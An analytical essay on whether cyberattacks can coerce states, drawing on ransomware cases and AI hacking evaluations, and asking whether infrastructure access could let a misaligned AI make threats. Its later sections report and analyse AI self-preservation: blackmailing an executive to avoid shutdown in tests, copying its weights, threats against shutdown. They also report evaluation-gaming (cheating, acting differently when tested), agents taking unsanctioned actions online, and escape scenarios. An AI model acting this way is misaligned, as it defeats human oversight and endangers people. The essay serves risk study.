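Costa Rica is a good test of whether hackers can coerce a state, because the attackers there stated their demands. In April 2022 Conti, a largely Russian-speaking gang, encrypted files at the finance ministry, then attacked more than two dozen other public bodies. It asked for $10 million, and the outgoing president refused. His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on the day he took office. The gang doubled its demand, told Costa Ricans to protest until the government paid, and threatened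 to overthrow the government. Customs officers went back to paper forms, and some teachers did not get their full pay.

By one estimate, businesses were losing about $30 million a day. Even the higher ransom was less than that, but the gang might not have kept its word, and other gangs would have learned that Costa Rica pays. A second gang attacked the public health service at the end of May and asked for $5 million, which the government also refused to pay. Hospitals had to put off tens of thousands of appointments. Tax and customs systems came back in June, with help from the United States, Spain and Microsoft.

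In February 2024, Change Healthcare found ransomware in its systems and disconnected them. Its owner, the insurer UnitedHealth, paid the ransom. Change Healthcare handles about 15 billion transactions a year between American pharmacies, hospitals and insurers. With its systems disconnected, many patients could not use their insurance to buy medicine, and hospitals could not collect what insurers owed them. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74 per cent of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care.

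UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and got very little for it. The gang's leaders kept the money and disappeared, the partner who had carried out the attack said he still had the stolen data (on about 190 million people), and a second gang then demanded another payment. UnitedHealth had to rebuild its systems anyway. The attack cost it about $3 billion that year, of which the ransom was less than 1 per cent. The gang's power to hurt was enough to win a concession, but paying brought UnitedHealth almost none of the relief that Schelling thought a bargain needs.

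Cyberattacks on hospitals have probably killed people. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2023 that ransomware caused between 42 and 67 deaths from 2016 to 2021 among hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled Americans. The estimate leaves out all other patients, so the total is higher. No blackout caused by hackers is known to have killed anyone.

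### Water and power in the summer of 2026

The most recent attacks came during the war between Iran and the United States. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that hackers targeted the control equipment of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in late July, including one in Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 people. Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, reports that utilities in several states had to issue boil-water notices or run their equipment by hand. The headline of TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* attributes a national total to CISA, the American government's cyber defence agency, but the article's summary refers to 100 exposed controllers, not 100 systems.

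These figures are counts of targets, and most of the targets' customers probably noticed nothing. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, describes the disruption as limited. In some towns the hackers changed the water pressure, and officials told people to boil their water as a precaution, since low pressure can let dirt into the pipes.

In July hackers also shut down a small British power plant for four days. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (2026) repeats a Telegraph report that this was believed to be the first attack of its kind. The British government told the BBC, as quoted in Slashdot's *Iran-linked Cyberattackers Shut Down a UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026), that the country's energy system was never at risk. This is plausible because grid operators keep enough spare capacity to cover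 the sudden loss of their largest power station. Losing a small one should not affect customers.

Nobody has proved who was responsible. American officials told ABC13 Houston (*Feds issue warning to local water systems over increased cyberattacks*, 2026) that Iranian groups may have been behind the Minnesota attacks, and the Telegraph blamed Iran-linked hackers for the British one. A security specialist quoted by Sabin had "medium confidence" that the same people did both. If Iran wanted to put pressure on the two governments, this was an odd way to do it, because nobody has made a demand they could meet and it is hard to bargain with an attacker who may deny involvement.

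### Why break-ins win few concessions

The political scientist Erik Gartzke made the best-known case against cyber coercion in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). He thought people who worried about what hackers could do to a country rarely asked what anyone would gain by doing it. Damage done through computers is usually temporary, so it is most useful to a country with an army ready to exploit the hours or days before the victim recovers. Such a country was already dangerous. On this view, hacking adds to military strength but doesn't replace it, which gives little support to decoupling.

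Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, conclude that hacking alone poorly meets the usual requirements for coercion, which are close to Schelling's, though it can help a country that is also applying other kinds of pressure. They examine six strategies of coercion and find three that might work with the technology of the time: wearing the enemy down, blocking its operations and paralysing its leadership. Punishment is not one of the three. Their conclusion resembles what Pape found about conventional bombing.

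In *Coercion through Cyberspace* (2018), Jon Lindsay and Gartzke explain why hacking is common but rarely severe. Hackers depend on deception, which is excellent for spying and sabotage but bad for making threats. Governments also avoid attacks that might bring military retaliation, and feel fairly free to do anything milder. If that is right, the modest harm in the table may partly reflect restraint, so it may not be the most that hackers could do.

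Lennart Maschmeyer puts more weight on practical difficulty. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argues that hackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. They work inside systems that other people designed and can change, and they fail if those people notice them. Learning such a system well enough to do serious harm takes time. Hackers who hurry are likely to do less damage or make mistakes, and the more damage they attempt, the more likely they are to be caught or cause unintended effects.

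Both Ukrainian blackouts took a long time to prepare, and their effects were over in hours. Russian military hackers gave up control of NotPetya, the malicious software they released in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread around the world within hours, hitting Russian companies too, and did about $10 billion of damage by an American government estimate. An attacker can't offer to stop harm it doesn't control, so NotPetya would have been useless for bargaining even if Russia had made a demand.

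Patient hackers sometimes manage both intensity and control. In December 2023, hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone operator, which had about 24 million customers. Service took about a week to return fully. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the company's network since at least May. Their work over more than six months produced one very large disruption and no known concession.

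Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness studied cyber operations between rival states in *Cyber Strategy* (2018) and found that only about one in twenty led to a concession. This figure slightly understates how often cyber coercion works, because many of the operations were spying, with no demand attached.

### A threat that can destroy itself

Access to a computer network, unlike a nuclear missile, usually loses its value once the enemy knows about it. If a country says it can switch off a particular city's water, the utility will look for the intruders, change passwords, disconnect equipment and prepare to run the pumps by hand. The country can protect its access by giving no details, but then nobody has much reason to believe the claim.

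A victim should give up something to avoid a threatened attack only if the concession costs it less than

b × q × H

where b is the chance, in the victim's eyes, that the threat is real, q is the chance that the access will still work after the warning, and H is the harm. Suppose that H is 100. A vague threat might have b = 0.1 and q = 0.8, and be worth a concession of up to 8. A detailed one might have b = 0.9, but because the defenders now know where to look, q falls to 0.2 and the threat is worth 18. If the attacker says nothing and simply attacks, the expected harm is 0.8 × 100 = 80. The numbers are invented, but they show why someone with good access may prefer to use it for sabotage in a war than for threats in peacetime. For a missile in a submarine, b and q can both be 0.9 and the threat is worth 81.

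Intruders also lose access over time when nobody makes a threat. Companies update software, replace equipment and close accounts, usually without knowing they are locking anyone out. A state that wants an attack ready for a future crisis therefore has to keep checking that it would still work, and each check gives the defenders a chance to notice the intrusion.

### Ransoms and access held in reserve

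Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files before demanding money, so they don't need the victim to believe in a hidden capability. Like Schelling's kidnapper, they offer to end the harm in return for payment, and the victim often has no other way to recover the files. Cyber coercion can clearly work on a large scale. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimates that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and a little over $800 million in 2024.

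But a victim can pay a ransom and survive, as with the Vikings' silver. Victims have also become harder to coerce. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with the gangs, found that 85 per cent of the victims it dealt with paid in early 2019 and about 25 per cent in late 2024. Better backups are one reason, and cases like UnitedHealth's are probably another. Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast, paid $4.4 million in 2021, but the gang's decryption key was so slow that the company relied mainly on its own backups.

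The other serious objection to the sceptics is that some access lasts for years. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had been inside the networks of some energy, water, transport and communications companies for at least five years. The agencies thought China wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or a war. Industrial equipment often runs for decades, and its owners cannot easily switch it off to repair a weakness. A specialist quoted by Sabin lists "difficulty patching" among the problems utilities have had for years. q stays high even after a warning if the owner can't fix the weakness.

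A state with access to hundreds of companies can also lose some of that access and still be able to threaten. It might therefore admit to having access without saying where. According to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese officials did something like this at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, in remarks that the Americans took as a warning about Taiwan. Nobody knows of an American concession that followed. But if the access makes an American president slower to intervene over Taiwan, there may never be any record of it.

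The sceptics seem right that secret access is a poor basis for specific demands between states. Their case is weaker if they conclude that it gives a state no influence at all. They also assume that skilled people need a long time to gain access, and AI may be changing that.

### What AI systems have done in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the hacking ability of advanced AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in a series of steps. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 did on it. The most recent averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no attempt got past the third.

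In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. It completed AISI's other range, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts but could not finish Cooling Tower. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, this does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office computing sections.

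AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a later version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate network in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Still, in about three months the best models had gone from never passing the third step to sometimes completing all seven. AISI does not appear to have announced a newer result for this range, although models have kept improving. In September OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. The examples in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) are a browser and an operating system, not industrial equipment.

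Several companies have run tests closer to real machinery. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen gave AI models eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. The models met every objective, adapted when blocked and made physical equipment move. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The intruders in Ukraine needed more than a year and a half to cause their first blackout, though unlike the models, they had to stay hidden inside real companies.

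A test by the security company Forescout went less smoothly, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*. Its researchers used Claude to adapt a known attack on one industrial controller to a related model, which took hours and cost hundreds of dollars, but they ended up wrecking the controller. That would satisfy a saboteur but not someone who wanted to switch the equipment off, make a demand and switch it on again. Maschmeyer's problem of control therefore seems to persist even where AI makes the work faster.

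*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack, without carrying any out. Three models produced a valid plan in about 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also regarded as among the most capable did so in 18 to 32 per cent. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell what explains the gap. It also sells protection against these attacks, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study.

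In August American agencies warned that hackers were using AI to write scripts for attacking industrial controllers in sectors such as water and energy (summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, 2026). Experts told Sabin that AI has not fundamentally changed how hackers get in. It saves them time and the trouble of learning about specialised equipment, which used to require getting hold of the device or reading its manuals.

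AI could weaken the argument about perishable access. If replacing lost access takes an afternoon instead of a year, an attacker is freer to reveal some of it to make a threat believable. AI can also speed up defenders' work. In the summer of 2025, researchers at an American national laboratory used Claude to reconstruct attacks on a simulated water treatment plant to test its defences. They estimated that the reconstruction took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. But a small-town water utility still needs staff and money to act on the results of such a test.

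### What the simulations leave out

AISI's ranges have no live defenders and none of the defensive software that a well-run company would have. The model starts with access to the network and is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. In a simulation, a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five tries, but on a real network the first failure might alert the defenders and spoil the other four. AISI says it is building ranges with active defences. It also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason for some caution about any of these scores.

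An undefended network may be fairly realistic for a small water utility, where one or two people look after the computers along with everything else. Simulations can also understate the danger because, as Sabin points out, industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went outside the test and took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

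Safety equipment also makes it harder for an intruder to cause serious physical harm. Dangerous plants have separate systems that shut them down when pressure or temperature gets too high, and many also have mechanical valves that no computer controls. In 2017 intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant got into the safety system, probably so that a later attack could cause an explosion or a leak. They made a mistake, and the system detected a fault and shut the plant down. Nobody was hurt. A simulated attack that ends when the model reaches the controls can't show whether safety equipment would have prevented harm.

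These tests also don't measure recovery, which made the biggest difference to how much people suffered in the real attacks. Ukrainians got their power back in hours because the companies still had crews who could work the switches by hand. American water utilities also switched to manual operation, and Costa Rica's customs officers had paper forms. Change Healthcare's customers had no good substitute for a company that handled so many of their payments, and the disruption there lasted much longer.

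Manual operation requires people who know the equipment and can reach it. A utility that has automated its substations and laid off its crews would probably take longer than six hours to recover. Crews are also limited in number, so outages from an attack on many utilities at once could last longer than those from an attack on three power companies, even if each break-in did no more damage. The summer's attacks on water systems were spread over many utilities, but most of the attacks did too little damage to test this.

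## Whether infrastructure access would give a misaligned AI the same power

Nuclear weapons let a country hurt another country's people without first defeating its army. An AI with enough access to infrastructure could do the same, because tanks and warships don't protect a power company's computers. Schelling wrote about governments, and none of the AI writers discussed below makes quite this argument, so applying his premises to AI is an inference.

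A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. This can happen because developers train a model by rewarding what it does and cannot simply write its aims into it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a program trained to race a boat in a video game. It earned points for hitting balloons along the course, so it circled a lagoon hitting balloons instead of finishing the race. A far more capable system with the wrong aims would have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could not pursue any aim afterwards, and one way to resist is to threaten people.

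Germany's V-2 showed that a weapon can reach people without doing them decisive harm. An AI's access to infrastructure would have to meet five conditions to give it anything like the power of a nuclear state.

1. Reach: the access gets to people without a military victory.
2. Severity: it can do great harm before they have time to adapt.
3. Survival: it still works after they have tried to remove it.
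4. Control: the AI can hold the harm back, and stop it if they comply.
5. Danger after defeat: beating the AI does not make them safe.

A country with missiles in submarines meets all five conditions, except that it can withhold a nuclear attack but cannot undo one.

### The break-in as a kind of victory

An intruder has to defeat the people companies employ to keep intruders out. This looks like the contests that attackers before 1945 had to win at sea or in the air. An intruder can switch off a city's power only after getting past the grid's defenders, may lose control again if they notice, and has to start over at the next company. A country can fire a ballistic missile at a city without winning any battle first. On this view, infrastructure access belongs with the bombing of Germany after the Allies had won in the air, and only nuclear weapons have let attackers hurt an enemy without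 first defeating its defenses.

But Schelling's premise concerns armed forces, and a break-in bypasses them, however strong they are. The defenders are company employees, who may not know they have lost. The Germans knew by the spring of 1944 that they could not stop the bombers, and they could at least disperse their factories, whereas a company that hasn't noticed an intruder has no reason to prepare.

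Both points seem right. Infrastructure access lets an attacker hurt people without a military victory, but not without winning some other contest. How much this matters depends on how hard that contest is, and AI may make it much easier. Like Brodie's atomic bombers, an AI could fail in most of its attacks and still get through in some. If it attacked 500 utilities with a 2 per cent chance of getting into each, it could expect to get into ten, and the chance of getting into none would be about 1 in 24,000. But an attacker that usually fails needs each success to do enormous harm, as an atomic bomb does when it destroys a city. Getting into an average utility would only interrupt service until crews restored it.

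### Three hypothetical cases

| Condition | An AI inside one regional grid | An AI inside many systems, with copies beyond its developer's reach | An AI that people have put in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | After one break-in | After many break-ins | No break-in needed |
| Severity | Limited, if crews can work by hand | Possibly very great, if there are too few crews | Very great, if nobody can run the systems by hand |
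| Survival | Poor | Good | Good, until people have a replacement |
| Control | Until crews take over | Only if the copies act together | Good |
| Danger after defeat | Little | Nobody could be sure | The service stops too |

Suppose an AI running in its developer's data centre has broken into the control systems of a grid that serves five million people. It threatens to cut off their power unless the developer agrees never to replace it. A blackout in winter would kill some of them, and damage to large transformers could make it last for weeks. But once the AI makes the threat, the operator knows where to look. Crews can disconnect the computers and work the switches by hand, as they did in Ukraine, and the developer can shut the model down, so the AI would lose its access if it didn't use it quickly.

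The AI's demand is also hard to grant. A government that agreed would be leaving in place a system that had just threatened to black out a region, and could expect more threats. The English kings who paid the Danes also faced repeated demands, although the Danes left for a while after being paid. This AI could do serious damage, but it would probably not get what it asked for.

An AI with lasting access to hundreds of systems, and with copies running on computers its developer does not control, comes closer to a country with missiles in submarines. If there are 50 copies and people have an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each one, the probability that they miss at least one is still 92 per cent. The AI could also cut off one town to prove that its threat is real, because doing so would reveal only part of its access.

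A surviving copy of the AI is less dangerous than a surviving missile because it can do nothing until it has access to infrastructure. But a country that has lost its missiles needs years to build more, while a copy might regain access in days or weeks. To be safe, people would have to find every copy, and they might never know whether they had. Having many copies would also cause a problem for the AI, because one copy's promise to stop is worthless if the others carry on. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate would in effect be a single decision-maker, but outsiders couldn't easily verify this.

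Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people such an attack would kill. If a whole country lost power for weeks, it would also lose running water, refrigerated medicines and most payments, and it would not have enough repair crews. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists possible "superweapons" that AI might give a state, including a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy another state's critical infrastructure. It classes this weapon as "subnuclear" because the victim would keep its nuclear deterrent. That deterrent offers some protection against a country with cities of its own, but very little against an AI.

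This case also goes well beyond anything that has happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, AI systems had kept running despite shutdown attempts only in certain laboratory settings. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model). The report judged that agents could not yet work alone for long enough to escape control, but added that the length of the tasks they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown about 2.7-fold between February and December, so the judgement is already old. Hiding many copies of a very large model would still be hard. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) notes that a small number of countries have most of the large AI data centres,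 which narrows the search.

An AI that people have put in charge of infrastructure does not need to break in or hide. Power companies, water utilities and hospitals might hand over their control systems because the AI runs them better and more cheaply than their staff did. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling mentions that Caesar kept several hundred hostages from the tribes of Gaul he considered unreliable, so that his threats did not depend on sending an expedition. The AI would be in much the same position, with the people who depend on these systems as its hostages, except that people would have given it this power voluntarily.

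Several writers expect people to become dependent in this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list the risk that competition may push people to rely on AI more and more, and so gradually hand over power, even if every system does what its users intend. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects savvy AI agents to "enmesh themselves in essential functions like power grids", which would make them harder to deactivate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an AI process can also keep running without any desire for self-preservation, because an institution depends on it.

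Anyone with the authority could switch this AI off, but that would stop the same services it might threaten to stop. The strength of the threat depends on how long people would need to replace the AI. In a country that loses $500 million a day without the services, avoiding the loss is worth $1 billion if crews can take over in two days. If the crews have retired and a replacement takes six months, it is worth about $90 billion. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that keeping crews who can work by hand matters more here than in either of the other cases.

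This AI could also bargain most effectively, because it can keep the power on for as long as people comply. It might never have to threaten anyone. A government that can't do without a system will put up with a lot of bad behaviour from it, much as a weak country may give way to a nuclear power before a crisis begins. But people can see their dependence growing and limit it by keeping some human crews, practising working by hand, and not giving every utility the same model. They can also replace the AI gradually, without first catching it doing anything wrong.

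### What a nuclear power does not have to worry about

An AI runs on the electricity and networks that it might threaten. Data centres use a great deal of power, and *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* adds that the supply has to be very reliable. Most have their own generators, but usually with fuel for only a few days. An AI could cut off a distant region without harming itself, but shutting down a whole country for months might also disrupt the AI's own power supply, the factories that make its chips and the people who repair both. A submarine's missiles do not depend in this way on the city they are aimed at. The AI therefore has most reason not to carry out its largest threat, at least until machines can run and repair these systems without people.

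Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, represents this dependence by a number, θ, in a model where people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If θ is 0, the AI can produce nothing without people, and if θ is 1, it does not need them at all. Let x₁ be the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI, and x₂ the share that sustains the workers and institutions the AI relies on. If the AI does not care about people, a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if

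θ < 1 − (the larger of x₁ and x₂)

If AI has made people four times as productive, they need only a quarter of the resources to live as well as before, so x₁ is 0.25. If x₂ is smaller than that, a deal is possible until θ reaches 0.75. Beyond that point, the AI can produce more alone than it could after giving people a quarter of everything. Once θ is 1, people can insist on their old standard of living only if a breakdown in bargaining would reduce what the AI could produce by more than a quarter.

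Mohseni assumes that the AI's dependence, and the relative cost that people can impose on it, both shrink as AI becomes more capable. The model does not prove either, and if new kinds of human work keep appearing, the dependence might last. The model does show how the power to hurt could matter even if nobody uses it. What each side gets from a bargain depends on what would happen without one. An AI able to cause months of blackouts could therefore reach a peaceful agreement that left people worse off than before AI existed. (The blackouts are an inference, since the model concerns the cost of conflict in general.)

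An AI also has no population to protect. Schelling retells the story of Hippias, a tyrant of Athens who was besieged on the Acropolis but had plenty of food and drink. When his enemies caught his children, he agreed to leave the country within five days. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) observes that AIs may have no civilians, cities or hostages like these. An AI still has things to lose, such as its computers and its chances of achieving its aims, but threatening those is close to threatening to switch it off.

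Schelling's point that victory no longer protects the winner applies differently to a conflict with an AI, because only one side has people to hurt. That side's best protection is to disarm the AI before it acts. This gives both sides a reason to move first, as vulnerable nuclear forces do.

However, people may be able to switch off an AI, which no country can do to its enemy's missiles. A developer can stop a model that runs only on its own machines, but nobody has a general way to stop one that runs elsewhere. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional machinery needed to halt dangerous AI around the world, which they say governments still have to build. They also say researchers have yet to work out a suitable emergency plan.

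Physical force might hurt the people it was meant to protect. Goldstein notes that data centres may be in cities, so attacking them could kill many civilians. Schelling mentions reports that North Korean and Chinese forces in the Korean War kept prisoners near likely targets to discourage bombing. Civilians living near data centres would also discourage an attack, without anyone intending it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from where people live, though their main concern is sabotage between rival states. Salib and Goldstein cite a RAND paper which argues that stopping a rogue AI (one outside human control) might require shutting down the internet worldwide. A shutdown would itself cause much of the harm the AI was threatening.

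### Whether people and an AI could strike a bargain

Most conflicts end without a war because war destroys things the two sides could have shared. Goldstein applies this idea to AIs with roughly human-level power. Suppose that people and an AI dispute resources worth 1, that a war would destroy a fifth of them, and that each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from a war, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than that. If each side instead believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.64, and no division can satisfy both.

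Goldstein considers such disagreement likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has ever fought a war like this. Infrastructure access would probably make the disagreement worse, since an AI would have good reason to keep the extent of its access secret.

Even if the two sides agreed about their chances, they might not trust each other to keep a deal. An AI that is becoming more powerful cannot convincingly promise to accept the same terms next year. Accepting an off switch creates the opposite problem, because the AI loses some of its power to enforce the rest of the agreement. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities and revives a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard that rivals publish price lists for the damage they might do. For AI, a list might match each human city with a cluster of computers, so that the AI also had something to lose. But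 losing a cluster would matter less to the AI if copies of it could run elsewhere.

Salib and Goldstein start from a gloomier position. In their game, people and a misaligned AI each choose to attack the other or to ignore it. If both ignore each other, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had ignored each other. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects its owner to switch it off.

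A promise not to delete the AI might help, but it would be fragile. With the original numbers, people could give the AI 1,500 and keep 3,500, which both would prefer to fighting. If attacking alone were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such promise would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and that would leave people with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. The article proposes instead that AIs should be able to own property and make contracts, so that both sides gain more from trade than from fighting. Judging by Mohseni's model, this depends on people still having something the AI needs.

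An attack in this game is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, and neither side can make a limited threat. Salib and Goldstein reason that an AI which killed one chief executive to avoid being shut down would face reprisals from a much larger group of people. An AI that blacked out a city as a warning would face the same response. This weakens the analogy with Schelling, whose coercer must be able to do some harm, offer to stop, and survive the reaction. An AI that expects people to destroy it after its first threat has more reason to stay hidden or use brute force.

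*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game whose outcome depends on how much an AI would gain by seizing control. People either trust the AI or try to shut it down before it causes trouble, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Conflict is the only equilibrium if fighting gives the AI at least as much as staying peaceful. Otherwise, peace is also possible, but only while each side expects the other to be peaceful.

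An AI that still needs people would harm itself by destroying them. It might therefore use threats instead, but carrying out the worst ones would harm it too. An AI that no longer needs people could do far more harm but would have less to gain by bargaining with them. (According to an opposing view that Mohseni cites, it would also have less reason to harm them.) If this inference is right, an AI is most likely to behave like Schelling's coercer while it depends only partly on people.

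In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, consider the reverse question of whether people could deter the AI. They argue that deterrence needs an adversary that notices threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour, and that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives. Once it could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions, legal liability and even physical force might stop working. They recommend closer monitoring, tighter secrecy about countermeasures, and emergency teams with equipment already in place.

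Generous and colleagues assert that retaliation cannot coerce such an AI, but they offer no test or model to support this. An AI that capable would surely notice a threat and weigh the consequences, since Salib and Goldstein give examples of much weaker models that already anticipate what others will do. Their claim that people would have nothing to threaten it with is more plausible, but it depends on the AI first securing its own computing power or energy. Until then, people can cut off its power, which works whether or not threats influence it. If Generous and colleagues are right, the result would be more one-sided than the nuclear balance, because the AI could still deter people.

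### Whether models make threats in tests

Salib and Goldstein describe earlier tests in which models were told that developers would replace them with systems that had different goals. Some models resisted, in one case by copying what they believed to be their own weights. Copying weights is evasion rather than coercion, because the model doesn't demand a concession from anyone.

In 2025 Anthropic tested for coercion directly by having models from several companies handle email at a fictional firm. A model could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid shutdown, so these rates do not indicate how often a model would blackmail someone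 in ordinary use. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case outside tests.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, hardly ever used blackmail in this sort of test. However, it often recognised that it was being tested, and when researchers suppressed this recognition inside the model, it behaved worse in some trials. The low rate is therefore only weak evidence about what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

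Blackmailing one man over an affair is on a much smaller scale than threatening a city with a blackout, but it has the same form as Schelling's bargain. The models did not have to break into anything, because the fictional firm had put them in charge of its email.
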